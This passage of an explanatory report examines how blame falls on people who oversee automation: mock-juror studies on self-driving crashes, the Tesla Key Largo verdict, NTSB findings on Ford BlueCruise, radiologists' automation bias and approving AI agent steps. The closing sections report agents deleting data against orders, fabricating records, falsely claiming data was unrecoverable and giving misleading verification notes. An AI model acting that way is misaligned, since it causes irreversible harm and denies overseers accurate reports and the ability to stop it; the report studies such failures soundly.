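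The pedestrian's rating averaged just over 50 in both studies and did not depend on who was driving. Agreement that nobody was responsible averaged about 33. Copp and colleagues also expected people to hold a large, wealthy company more responsible than a small one, but found no sign of this.

Participants also judged criminal liability. Among those who read that oversight was required, 56 per cent in the first study and 58 per cent in the second said Kate should be criminally responsible. For the company's chief executive, the figures were 33 and 55 per cent. Many participants were therefore willing to go further than Arizona's prosecutors, who charged nobody at Uber except Vasquez.

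Participants rated the company knowing little more than that its self-driving car had killed someone. The story does not mention the NTSB's findings that Uber had switched off emergency braking and removed a second operator, and that its supervisors rarely checked videos. Participants who knew of these findings would probably have judged the company more harshly.

In the second study, Copp and colleagues asked about blame as well as responsibility. The two sets of answers were closely related and followed the same pattern. This finding, together with Awad and Levine's comparison of blame and causal responsibility, makes it less likely that the Delft results depended on the word "responsible", at least when the driver is plainly distracted.

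### Removing the override

People blame the human much less and the maker more if the human cannot override the car. In Awad and Levine's second study, some participants read about a version of the robocar in which Hank had no way to intervene.

| | Hank | Car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hank can override | 70 | 60 |
| Hank cannot override | 33 | 76 |

Hank's rating fell by 38 points while the maker's rose by only 16, so more of the blame disappeared than shifted to the maker. In the story where Hank could intervene, he also decided not to, so the 38-point difference combines the effect of being able to intervene with the effect of knowingly choosing not to.

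According to Copp and colleagues, McManus and Rutchick described a crash that would kill either the driver or two construction workers. People blamed the owner of an automated car less than the driver of an ordinary one, unless the owner had programmed the car himself. If the car had an override switch, they blamed the owner about as much as an ordinary driver when he did not use it, and more when he did.

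People still assign some blame to a human who cannot intervene. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37 per cent of undergraduates blamed the driver of a fully automated car. Awad and Levine suggest that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility just by getting in. However, their participants also rated drivers who had made no mistake at 16 to 24, so much of Hank's rating of 33 may reflect a reluctance to use the bottom of the scale.

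In court, the blame that people assign to a machine has to go to somebody else. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that an AI system could not bear legal fault, the jurors often shifted part of its share to the user or the victim.

Copp and colleagues interpret Awad and Levine's findings as support for Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, which they say applies even to people with limited control. But Hank had complete control, since participants knew that his override would work. A monitor who has a second to react, or whose attention has faded after two hours, may have an override that is useless in practice. Elish's idea concerns monitors like these, so an experiment on it would have to describe an override that comes too late to help.

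### Whether anyone could have noticed the hazard

In Awad and Levine's "missed intervention", the robocar senses the man in the road and Hank decides not to override it. Participants do not read that Hank sees the man, but he could hardly decide not to override a danger he was unaware of, so his miss is not a failure to notice. This puts him close to the intentional branch of the path model of blame, where an observer asks what his reasons were instead of whether he could have prevented the death, though the story gives no reasons.

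His rating of only 73 in the first study is therefore odd. Robyn also scored 73 in the Delft experiment when she had paid full attention but failed to take over. The samples and questions were different, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, a man who knowingly let someone die and an attentive driver who failed to react in time got the same score, so a rating in the seventies is weak evidence that people think a monitor could have noticed the danger.

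Kate's case is a miss of kind (c), since she was looking at her phone. Copp and colleagues varied her duty to watch but not her chance of seeing the pedestrian. Participants did not learn whether it was dark, how long the pedestrian was in view or how long Kate had been supervising the car, so they could not have concluded that the hazard was practically undetectable.

Franklin and colleagues came closest to varying this by making some situations harder than others. Participants blamed drivers about 26 points less in complex situations than in simple ones, so people make allowances when a task is visibly difficult. But these drivers were not monitoring a machine, and the difficulty came from the traffic. Monitoring can look easy to an observer but be hard after a long uneventful stretch. None of these experiments tested whether describing such a stretch makes people more forgiving.

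## The Key Largo and BlueCruise crashes

Participants in these experiments judged a crash from a few paragraphs, whereas juries and accident investigators see recordings from the car and hear from experts. In 2025, a federal jury had to decide how far the driver's inattention explained a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, and how far the system's design did. The NTSB did the same in 2026 for two crashes involving Ford cars. All three drivers were using partial automation, and they were private motorists like the commuter, not trained operators like Vasquez.

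### The Key Largo verdict

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a road he knew well. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. He was talking on his phone when he dropped it and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked off the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

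McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's estate, and their case against Tesla went to trial. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla's share of the compensation was 19.5 million dollars for the estate and 23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about 243 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a 60-million-dollar settlement before the trial.

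The jury's division of fault determined only part of what Tesla owes. Tesla owes only its own 33 per cent of the compensation, so McGee's 67 per cent reduced the company's share from about 129 million dollars to 43 million. But the 200 million dollars in punitive damages fall on Tesla alone and make up more than four-fifths of what it owes. They also required a more serious finding than the 33 per cent did, because a company can be liable for a defective design without having been careless, whereas Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional or grossly negligent conduct.

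In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September the plaintiffs urged that court to uphold the verdict (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash. The appeal was still pending.

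### The arguments over McGee's car

The plaintiffs said Autopilot was defective because McGee could use it on a road it was not designed for, it checked his attention only by sensing his hands on the wheel, and the car's emergency braking responded only to vehicles ahead in its own lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate, and argue on appeal that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that Tesla had tried to stop the case before trial by blaming the driver, but the court held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective.

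In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which prevented the cruise control from braking, and the car displayed a message to that effect. It gave him four visual warnings and one audible warning in the last 75 seconds. He had come to that stop sign dozens of times, and each time the car had stopped only because he braked. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had never read the owner's manual, and he had not heard or read the statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the plaintiffs relied on.

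The motion is one side's account, but these facts make it hard to argue that McGee missed a hidden failure. He knew about the stop sign and knew that Autopilot would not stop for it. This was a miss of kind (c), because he chose to look for the phone and the danger was far from practically undetectable. The plaintiffs' better argument was that the design made him more willing to look away.

Tesla says its tests showed that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the SUV at that speed. That is relevant only to the complaint about emergency braking. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or if a camera had detected that McGee was looking down, he might have been watching the road and braked. Tesla replies that at the time only one car, a Cadillac, restricted its system to certain roads, and only four models used cameras to watch the driver. It also says that someone reckless enough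 to search for a phone at that speed would have done it in any car.

Tesla also objects to calling McGee complacent, because he was driving aggressively. People reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too, so the crash alone cannot show that he was relying on Autopilot. But the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot had repeatedly locked him out on earlier trips for taking his hands off the wheel. This suggests that he was used to leaving the driving to the car, and that Tesla's system could detect the habit but did not stop him from using Autopilot again.

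### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise steers, brakes and accelerates, and on certain mapped highways it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The details below come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

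| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph; the limit was 70 | 72 mph; the limit was 45 |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Mostly on the centre screen | On the road throughout |
| System's rating of the driver | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
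| Driver ahead | Changed lanes and avoided the stopped car | Swerved past the stopped cars, then lost control |
| Ford driver's sobriety | Police found no signs of intoxication | Impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis |

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour. At long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous on a highway. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current versions to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence in such conditions. Ford could therefore say that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as quoted by Skores in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

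Drivers had little chance of learning about this limit. The owner's manual told them to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph threshold. Below that speed, the cruise control can brake for stationary vehicles, so a driver who had seen it do so might reasonably expect it to do the same on an open highway.

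### How the cars checked attention

A driver-monitoring system estimates whether the driver is supervising the automation and warns her if she seems not to be. When BlueCruise is in hands-free mode, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds straight, the car issues an alert. If the driver still does not look back, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes.

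The timer resets whenever the camera detects a look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the trip with her eyes off the road, without getting an alert. The San Antonio driver came close to this in the last five seconds before the crash. The system classified him as attentive even though he looked at the road three times for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, and spent most of the remaining time looking at the screen that displayed his navigation directions.

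In Philadelphia the camera system made a different mistake. It recorded the driver's gaze as on the road because it could not distinguish the road from an object held in front of it. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. She could have read her phone in that position for the whole trip without triggering an alert.

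McGee's car had no such camera, but Tesla says its sensors detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, while he was feeling around for his phone. Both cars measured something that usually accompanies attention, but each driver could satisfy the measurement without watching the road.

The NTSB wants Ford's system to add up short glances over a longer period and to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also wants federal rules requiring effective monitoring in every new car with partial automation. These changes should catch more drivers who look away. They would help less with drivers like those on the Volvo test track who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, because the camera cannot detect whether a driver is waiting for the car to brake.

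### Whether the Honda was noticeable

The account of the driver ahead of the Ford in San Antonio is a rough guide to whether anyone could have noticed the stopped Honda CR-V. She was in the same lane, travelling at 65 to 70 miles an hour and preparing to take the next exit. She narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes faster than usual, though she said she did not "jerk" the car.

She also told investigators that she did not recall seeing any lights on the Honda. WTOP, carrying an Associated Press report, made the claim firmer, saying she had told investigators that the car's tail lights and hazard lights were not working. But a brake light or a parking light was probably on at impact. A laboratory examination found that the filament of a left rear bulb had stretched, as happens when a lit bulb suffers a sudden shock. Police video from after the crash shows the tail lights on and a hazard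 light flashing.

The Honda was on a straight stretch of highway with street lighting, whether or not its own lights were on. The other driver estimated that the crash happened between 5 and 15 seconds after she changed lanes. At its speed, the Ford would have covered about 167 metres in five seconds. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have needed 163 metres to stop. So even if the crash came only five seconds after the lane change, a driver who was fairly slow to react could have stopped in time if he noticed the Honda as soon as the other car moved out of the way. He might not have noticed it that soon, because a dark car can be hard to see from that far away at night, but he could also have changed lanes.

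The Ford's records show that its driver had a chance to see the Honda. The car alerted him eight seconds before impact. It gave no further alert, so he must have looked up within the next few seconds, when the Honda was roughly 170 to 270 metres away. He may have looked for only a fraction of a second. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

We can't infer from one driver's escape how many people would have avoided the Honda, and she was driving by hand. As Green argued about Tempe, a person supervising automation may respond more slowly than a person driving. But the Ford driver can't easily blame long monitoring, because the trip had lasted about 26 minutes and the car had switched several times between manual and automated driving. His best defence is that he was looking at navigation directions, which is part of driving. Even so, giving the highway less than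 half a second out of five is not a sensible way to divide attention between it and a map. His miss looks like kind (c), although a working monitoring system might have interrupted it.

The Philadelphia crash was harder for any driver to avoid. The stopped cars were on a curve, in a poorly lit stretch between two street lamps. The driver who swerved past them noticed them in time to miss them, but she crashed into the barriers.

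### Alcohol and complacency in Philadelphia

Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with DUI homicide (causing a death while driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs). In late March 2026, WTOP reported that the case was pending with no trial date. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, she told a state trooper she did not know what had happened and might have passed out. The camera image shows her eyes open two seconds before impact, so she was probably conscious then.

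The prosecution will be a poor test of how the law treats complacent monitors. A sober driver who missed the same cars while supervising BlueCruise would not face this charge. A conviction would punish the defendant for driving while impaired, a danger anyone can foresee before setting off. Complacency, by contrast, develops while the driver uses a system that seems to work.

There is also little sign that prolonged supervision wore down her attention. The car's records show that the final period of automated driving began 1 minute and 43 seconds before the crash, and that hands-free mode came on 17 seconds later. She may have come to trust BlueCruise on earlier trips, and the NTSB thinks overreliance on it likely played a part. But alcohol, a phone and driving 27 miles an hour over the limit would explain a late response in any car.

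Public statements about the two crashes sometimes blur this distinction. ArcaMax quotes a Ford spokesperson, Amy Mast, describing alcohol impairment as a key factor in the crashes. In San Antonio, the drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. His drinking may explain why the Honda was in the lane, but not why the Ford driver failed to see it.

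Alcohol can also change how a jury sees the manufacturer. Marquette Law School notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. But that driver was on the plaintiffs' side, while the victims in Key Largo were bystanders, so alcohol alone cannot explain the different verdicts.

### A jury's percentages and an investigator's causes

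The NTSB named the San Antonio driver's failure to respond to the Honda as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed this failure to distraction, likely from the navigation display, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation and disengagement from driving. It listed the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the road, as contributing factors. In Philadelphia, it named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and attributed it to impairment and phone distraction. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to make its speed-limiting system work properly with BlueCruise.

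Like the Miami jury, the NTSB put the driver's lapse ahead of the system's design, but it also linked that lapse to the automation the driver was using. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla without giving an explanation. The jurors could have held Tesla partly at fault for failing to monitor McGee, for letting him use Autopilot on that road, for the limits of its emergency braking or for poor warnings. Tesla complains that nobody can tell which of these the jury accepted. The verdict therefore does not show that the jurors regarded inattention as a predictable effect of automation.

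The punitive damages are even harder to interpret, because the jury also heard accusations that Tesla had concealed data from McGee's car. Tesla says the court had found no bad faith, but Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, much of the $243 million reflects what jurors thought of Tesla's behaviour after the crash.

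The NTSB's ranking also has gaps. It left the software's failure in Tempe off its list of causes, but in San Antonio it counted a similar failure as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia the Ford's systems again failed to respond to stationary vehicles, but the NTSB listed the speed-limiting problem instead, perhaps because investigators thought that at 45 miles an hour the car would have been more likely to warn the driver or soften the impact. So a factor's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it made no difference.

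The NTSB's word "overreliance" also needs a standard for how much reliance is reasonable, as Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency. The San Antonio driver relied on his car too much by almost any standard. How much reliance would have been reasonable is less clear, since Ford had not told him that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at his speed. The NTSB's recommendations reflect this better than its statement of cause does. It addressed all six new recommendations to Ford and two federal bodies, and they include guidelines for dealing with known limitations of these systems.

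Awad and Levine had worried that juries would be too easy on manufacturers, and the Key Largo verdict alone cannot show whether they were right. If their participants' ratings were converted into shares of the total blame, a human monitor would get about 54 per cent. The jury gave McGee a larger share, but he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator. It also ordered Tesla to pay far more than the company could have settled for.

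### Blame for a system that cannot be at fault

The Key Largo jury could divide fault between McGee and Tesla but could not assign any to Autopilot itself, so jurors who blamed Autopilot had to put that blame on the driver or the company. Nguyen and colleagues put mock jurors in a similar position. At first, 36 per cent of participants gave an AI system some of the fault in at least one of the two cases they judged. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

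Three participants first gave identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company that deployed the AI system, 35 for its user and 15 for the system itself. One later moved the system's 15 per cent to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third cut the company's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

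Some of the system's share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the system. All of these cases count as shifting blame away from the company if the company should have absorbed the system's whole share. If the other parties' shares only had to stay in proportion, the figure falls to 27 per cent. This lower figure is better evidence that people look for another person to blame, because the 73 per cent includes participants who merely rescaled their answers. The user, the closest counterpart to a monitor, gained more than a proportional share in about one case in six.

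McGee's 67 per cent may therefore include some blame that jurors would have given to Autopilot if they could, but the verdict doesn't show whether it does. The experiment also only loosely resembles a monitor's case. Its four scenarios involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data, and the harm in each came from generative AI. None of the users had the job of watching a reliable system for a rare failure. Participants could blame them for what they asked the AI to do or for using it carelessly, but not for losing concentration while it worked.

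## Radiologists and other people who check AI output

A radiologist who reads scans alongside an AI system has the job of catching its errors. She has the scan in front of her and usually has more than a few seconds to decide, so her task looks easier than a driver's. But she reads one scan after another, and the AI is usually right. If she misses an error, a lawyer can later show a jury exactly what she missed.

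### A missed brain bleed

In 2025 NEJM AI published a mock-juror experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University. They recruited "only everyday people" and no radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One group of 652 read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Participants answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient (Cheng and Shroff, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

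Each participant read one of five versions. In three of them, the radiologist worked without AI, with an AI system that also missed the abnormality, or with one that found it. The other two also gave an error rate for the AI. The article *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports how many participants sided with the plaintiff.

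| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the bleed, the share siding with the plaintiff was 17 points higher than when there was no AI. Participants may have taken the AI's success as proof that the bleed was visible. By the same logic, a miss by the AI should suggest that the bleed was hard to see, but the share was only 6 points lower in that version than with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. With about 130 people in each version, the experiment could have failed to detect a benefit of 10 points or more, so AuntMinnie's conclusion that the AI's miss "neither helped nor harmed" the defence is too firm.

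The version in which the AI missed the bleed and the radiologist failed to catch its error is the closest to a missed automation failure. Half the participants found that the radiologist had breached her duty, and in the cancer case nearly two-thirds did. But the shares were similar when no AI was involved, so these participants may have been judging only the missed diagnosis.

These cases were also much less detailed than a real trial, where jurors may see the scan, with an expert pointing to the bleed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once lay jurors can see an abnormality themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

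### What the error rates changed

Where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, some participants learned that the AI had a false omission rate of 1 per cent, meaning that one in every 100 scans it calls clear contains an abnormality. With this information, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from 50 per cent to 34 per cent. In the cancer case it fell by 7 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

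Where the AI had found the bleed, the error rate was a false discovery rate of 50 per cent, meaning that half the scans it flags are normal. This lowered the share from 73 per cent to 49, which makes sense because a radiologist who overrules the AI's warning will often be right if half of its warnings are false.

The effect of the 1 per cent rate is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that reminding people of the AI's imperfection makes them more forgiving of errors in general, and Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as magic. But an AI that is right about 99 clear scans in 100 also sounds very reliable, so participants may have thought that the radiologist could sensibly rely on it, or that a bleed it had missed must have been nearly invisible. An experiment could separate these explanations by raising the rate to 20 per cent. The radiologist should benefit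 at least as much if the reminder of imperfection explains the effect, but less if the AI's reliability does.

Participants who inferred that the bleed was nearly invisible concluded more than the false omission rate supports. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The AI flags 20 scans, 10 of them correctly, and clears the other 980, missing 10 bleeds. Its false omission rate is about 1 per cent and its false discovery rate is 50 per cent, as in the experiment, yet it misses half of all bleeds. If 110 of the 1,000 scans had shown a bleed, an AI with the same two rates would have missed only about 8 of them.

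To judge whether the radiologist could have noticed this bleed, a juror would need to know how often other radiologists miss similar bleeds, which neither error rate measures.

### Automation bias

A juror would also need to know whether the AI's mistake made the radiologist's more likely. People show automation bias when they give an automated recommendation too much weight and so accept or miss its errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured this bias by having radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results they believed came from different AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong.

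Four of the wrong results labelled a patient with lung cancer "normal". Without AI, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for these patients in 2.7 per cent of readings. After seeing the wrong result, they failed to do so in 21 to 33 per cent, depending on how the researchers presented it.

This pilot study had five radiologists in its analysis, so each figure is based on about 20 readings. The 95 per cent interval is 0.4 to 16 per cent for the lowest rate and 21.5 to 46.9 per cent for the highest. An older study of mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, is consistent with these results. When a computer aid had missed a cancer, 21 per cent of readers who used the aid identified the cancer, compared with 46 per cent of readers who worked without the aid.

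The 2.7 per cent probably understates how often unaided radiologists miss cancer in practice. Half of the X-rays showed cancer, far more than in a clinic, and the radiologists readily ordered further scans, which made them less likely to miss a case. Even without AI, they ordered scans in about half of their readings of the eight healthy patients whom the AI would later call abnormal.

Still, the wrong result made radiologists miss cancers they had been able to see. Such a miss resembles kind (b), except that the monitor's performance was impaired by a word on the screen rather than by a long watch. The failure was detectable in practice, because radiologists caught the cancer in at least two-thirds of readings despite the wrong result. As on the Volvo test track, most people succeeded, but so many failed that a miss is poor evidence of unusual carelessness.

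### Reading the scan twice

A radiologist can guard against this influence by reading the scan before she sees the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the Brown team tested whether this would also reduce blame. In their story, the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the participants told that she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 75 per cent (106 of 142) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 53 per cent (74 of 140) of those told that she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

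In the second version, the radiologist missed the same bleed twice, and participants judged her less harshly. They may have given her credit for taking more care or for forming her own opinion, but Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the experiment did not examine their reasons. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help her when the AI has also missed the abnormality. A first, independent reading would help the patient most in that case.

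The results of both juror experiments give radiologists a reason to go along with the AI. Baird told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects patients to undergo unnecessary tests as a result. The X-ray pilot offers a little support for this. When the AI wrongly labelled a healthy patient abnormal, radiologists ordered a follow-up scan in 86 per cent of readings if they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in 80.5 per cent if they believed it would be deleted.

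Doctors may be no more forgiving than lay jurors when a colleague overrules an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the German physicians rated accepting it as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.0 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale). The Americans' ratings were 5.5 and 4.7. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

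A doctor who rejected the standard dose departed from normal practice as well as from the AI's advice, so deference to the AI doesn't fully explain the difference. No one had overlooked anything, either. But in Germany a court-appointed doctor's opinion often decides a malpractice case, and Tacconelli and colleagues give no reason to think that such experts would remove the pressure Baird describes.

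### How responsible overseers feel

These experiments all asked outsiders to judge the monitor. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked the monitors themselves, to find out whether people feel less responsible for the outcome when an AI narrows their choices to make their decisions safer.

In one study, 274 people recruited online watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound signalled a problem with the drone, such as a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six, some with four, some with two and some with only one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every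 action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one.

Afterwards, participants rated how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were. Those with only one available action rated themselves less responsible than those with more. They also felt they had contributed less to the outcome and understood less. The groups with two, four and six actions did not detectably differ, so even one alternative seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible.

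People with a single action also made better decisions. Those with more choices had chosen wrongly more often before the questionnaire, so they had more crashes to feel responsible for. Part of the difference in how responsible people felt may reflect those extra crashes instead of the freedom to choose.

It is also unclear whether responsibility moved to the AI. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. But the results include a significant difference in ratings of the AI, though not of the developer, between people with one action and people with six.

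The participants had no special experience of overseeing drones, and no real drone crashed. More importantly for monitors, an alarm signalled the failure, so nobody had to notice it. This is therefore evidence about people who have too little choice over how to respond. Outsiders in Awad and Levine's experiment also held a man much less responsible when he could not override his car. The two findings agree as long as the lack of choice is obvious.

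A monitor's lack of control is less obvious when she can reject the AI's recommendations but doing so would not help. Every participant could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers might add such choices to keep a human nominally responsible. An outsider who learned only that the overseer "could have rejected the AI's recommendation" might blame her as if she had been in full control.

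### Approving an AI agent's steps

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask for the user's permission along the way, so the person who requested the work also has to monitor it.

Suppose an accountant has an AI agent update her firm's supplier records, and it asks her to approve 240 steps in a morning. Checking each for a minute would take four hours, so she spends five seconds on most of them. One step imports a new invoice. An hour later, another changes the supplier's bank details to match the invoice. A third schedules the payment, with a note from the agent that it has verified the account, though it only counted the digits in the account number. The invoice was forged, and the money goes to a thief.

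Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The vigilance decrement involves waiting for a rare signal, whereas the accountant is interrupted all morning, though rarely by a request she should refuse. Her situation is closer to the simulated cockpit, where people with other work stopped checking a gauge that had been reliable.

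Mitchell and colleagues' article is a position paper, so it reviews other people's research and argues from it. Researchers have measured automation bias and complacency many times, but mostly with older kinds of automation, and direct evidence about agents is more limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They cite earlier publications and users' own accounts as evidence of approval fatigue, but give no figure for how much less carefully people read the two-hundredth request than the first. Their larger claim, that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires, is plausible but unproven, because it extrapolates from studies of other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

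Even a tireless accountant might have approved all three steps, because each was the kind of thing she had asked for. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that users authorise a task, but agents ask permission for single operations, and the harm appears only in the outcome. A log could record that the user approved 47 steps without recording what those steps would lead to.

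This argument rests on news reports, and not all of them fit it well. In Huang's main example, an agent made by the company Replit deleted 1,206 executives' records from an investor's database and created thousands of fake ones. Deleting that many records does not look harmless. The more instructive part came afterward, when the investor asked whether the data could be recovered and the agent incorrectly said no.

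A driver can look at the road and a radiologist can look at the scan, but an agent's user often has to rely on the agent's own report of what it has done. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect why it acted and that its reports can conceal failures. If the accountant had only the agent's note about the bank account, nobody in her position could have noticed the fraud, and her miss is of kind (a). If she could have opened the invoice and seen a suspicious address, her miss is of kind (b), because a colleague checking only that payment would probably have caught the fraud.

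A prosecutor might call it kind (c), because she chose to spend five seconds on each request. But if her employer expected the work by lunchtime, she could not check every step properly. By Moray and Inagaki's reasoning, someone would have to show that she had divided her time badly, for instance by giving a payment no more attention than a change of postcode.

She need not do all of this checking herself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of oversight, with some people reviewing single outputs as they appear and others looking for patterns over days or weeks. An auditor who compared a month's changes of bank details with suppliers' confirmed accounts could find a fraud that could not be seen in any single step. If the firm employed nobody to do this, that is a reason to blame the firm.

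Gaube and colleagues also point out that noticing an error only helps if the overseer can act on it. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who noticed an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop. The agent kept deleting them until she shut it down by hand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, a category that generally includes AI for reading medical scans. Article 14 mainly regulates design. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

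Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. A hospital, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These duties fall on the hospital, so a radiologist on its staff does not break the Act merely by missing a tumour. A doctor in private practice might be a deployer herself.

Neither article settles who is at fault when an overseer misses an error. Article 14 neither makes her liable for the miss nor excuses her if the error was practically undetectable. A court would have to decide fault under other rules, though it might treat a breach of the Act as evidence against the provider or the hospital. Huang adds that Article 14 does not specify whether people must oversee each operation or the outcome. Software that updates supplier records would probably not count as high-risk, so the article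 is unlikely to help the accountant.

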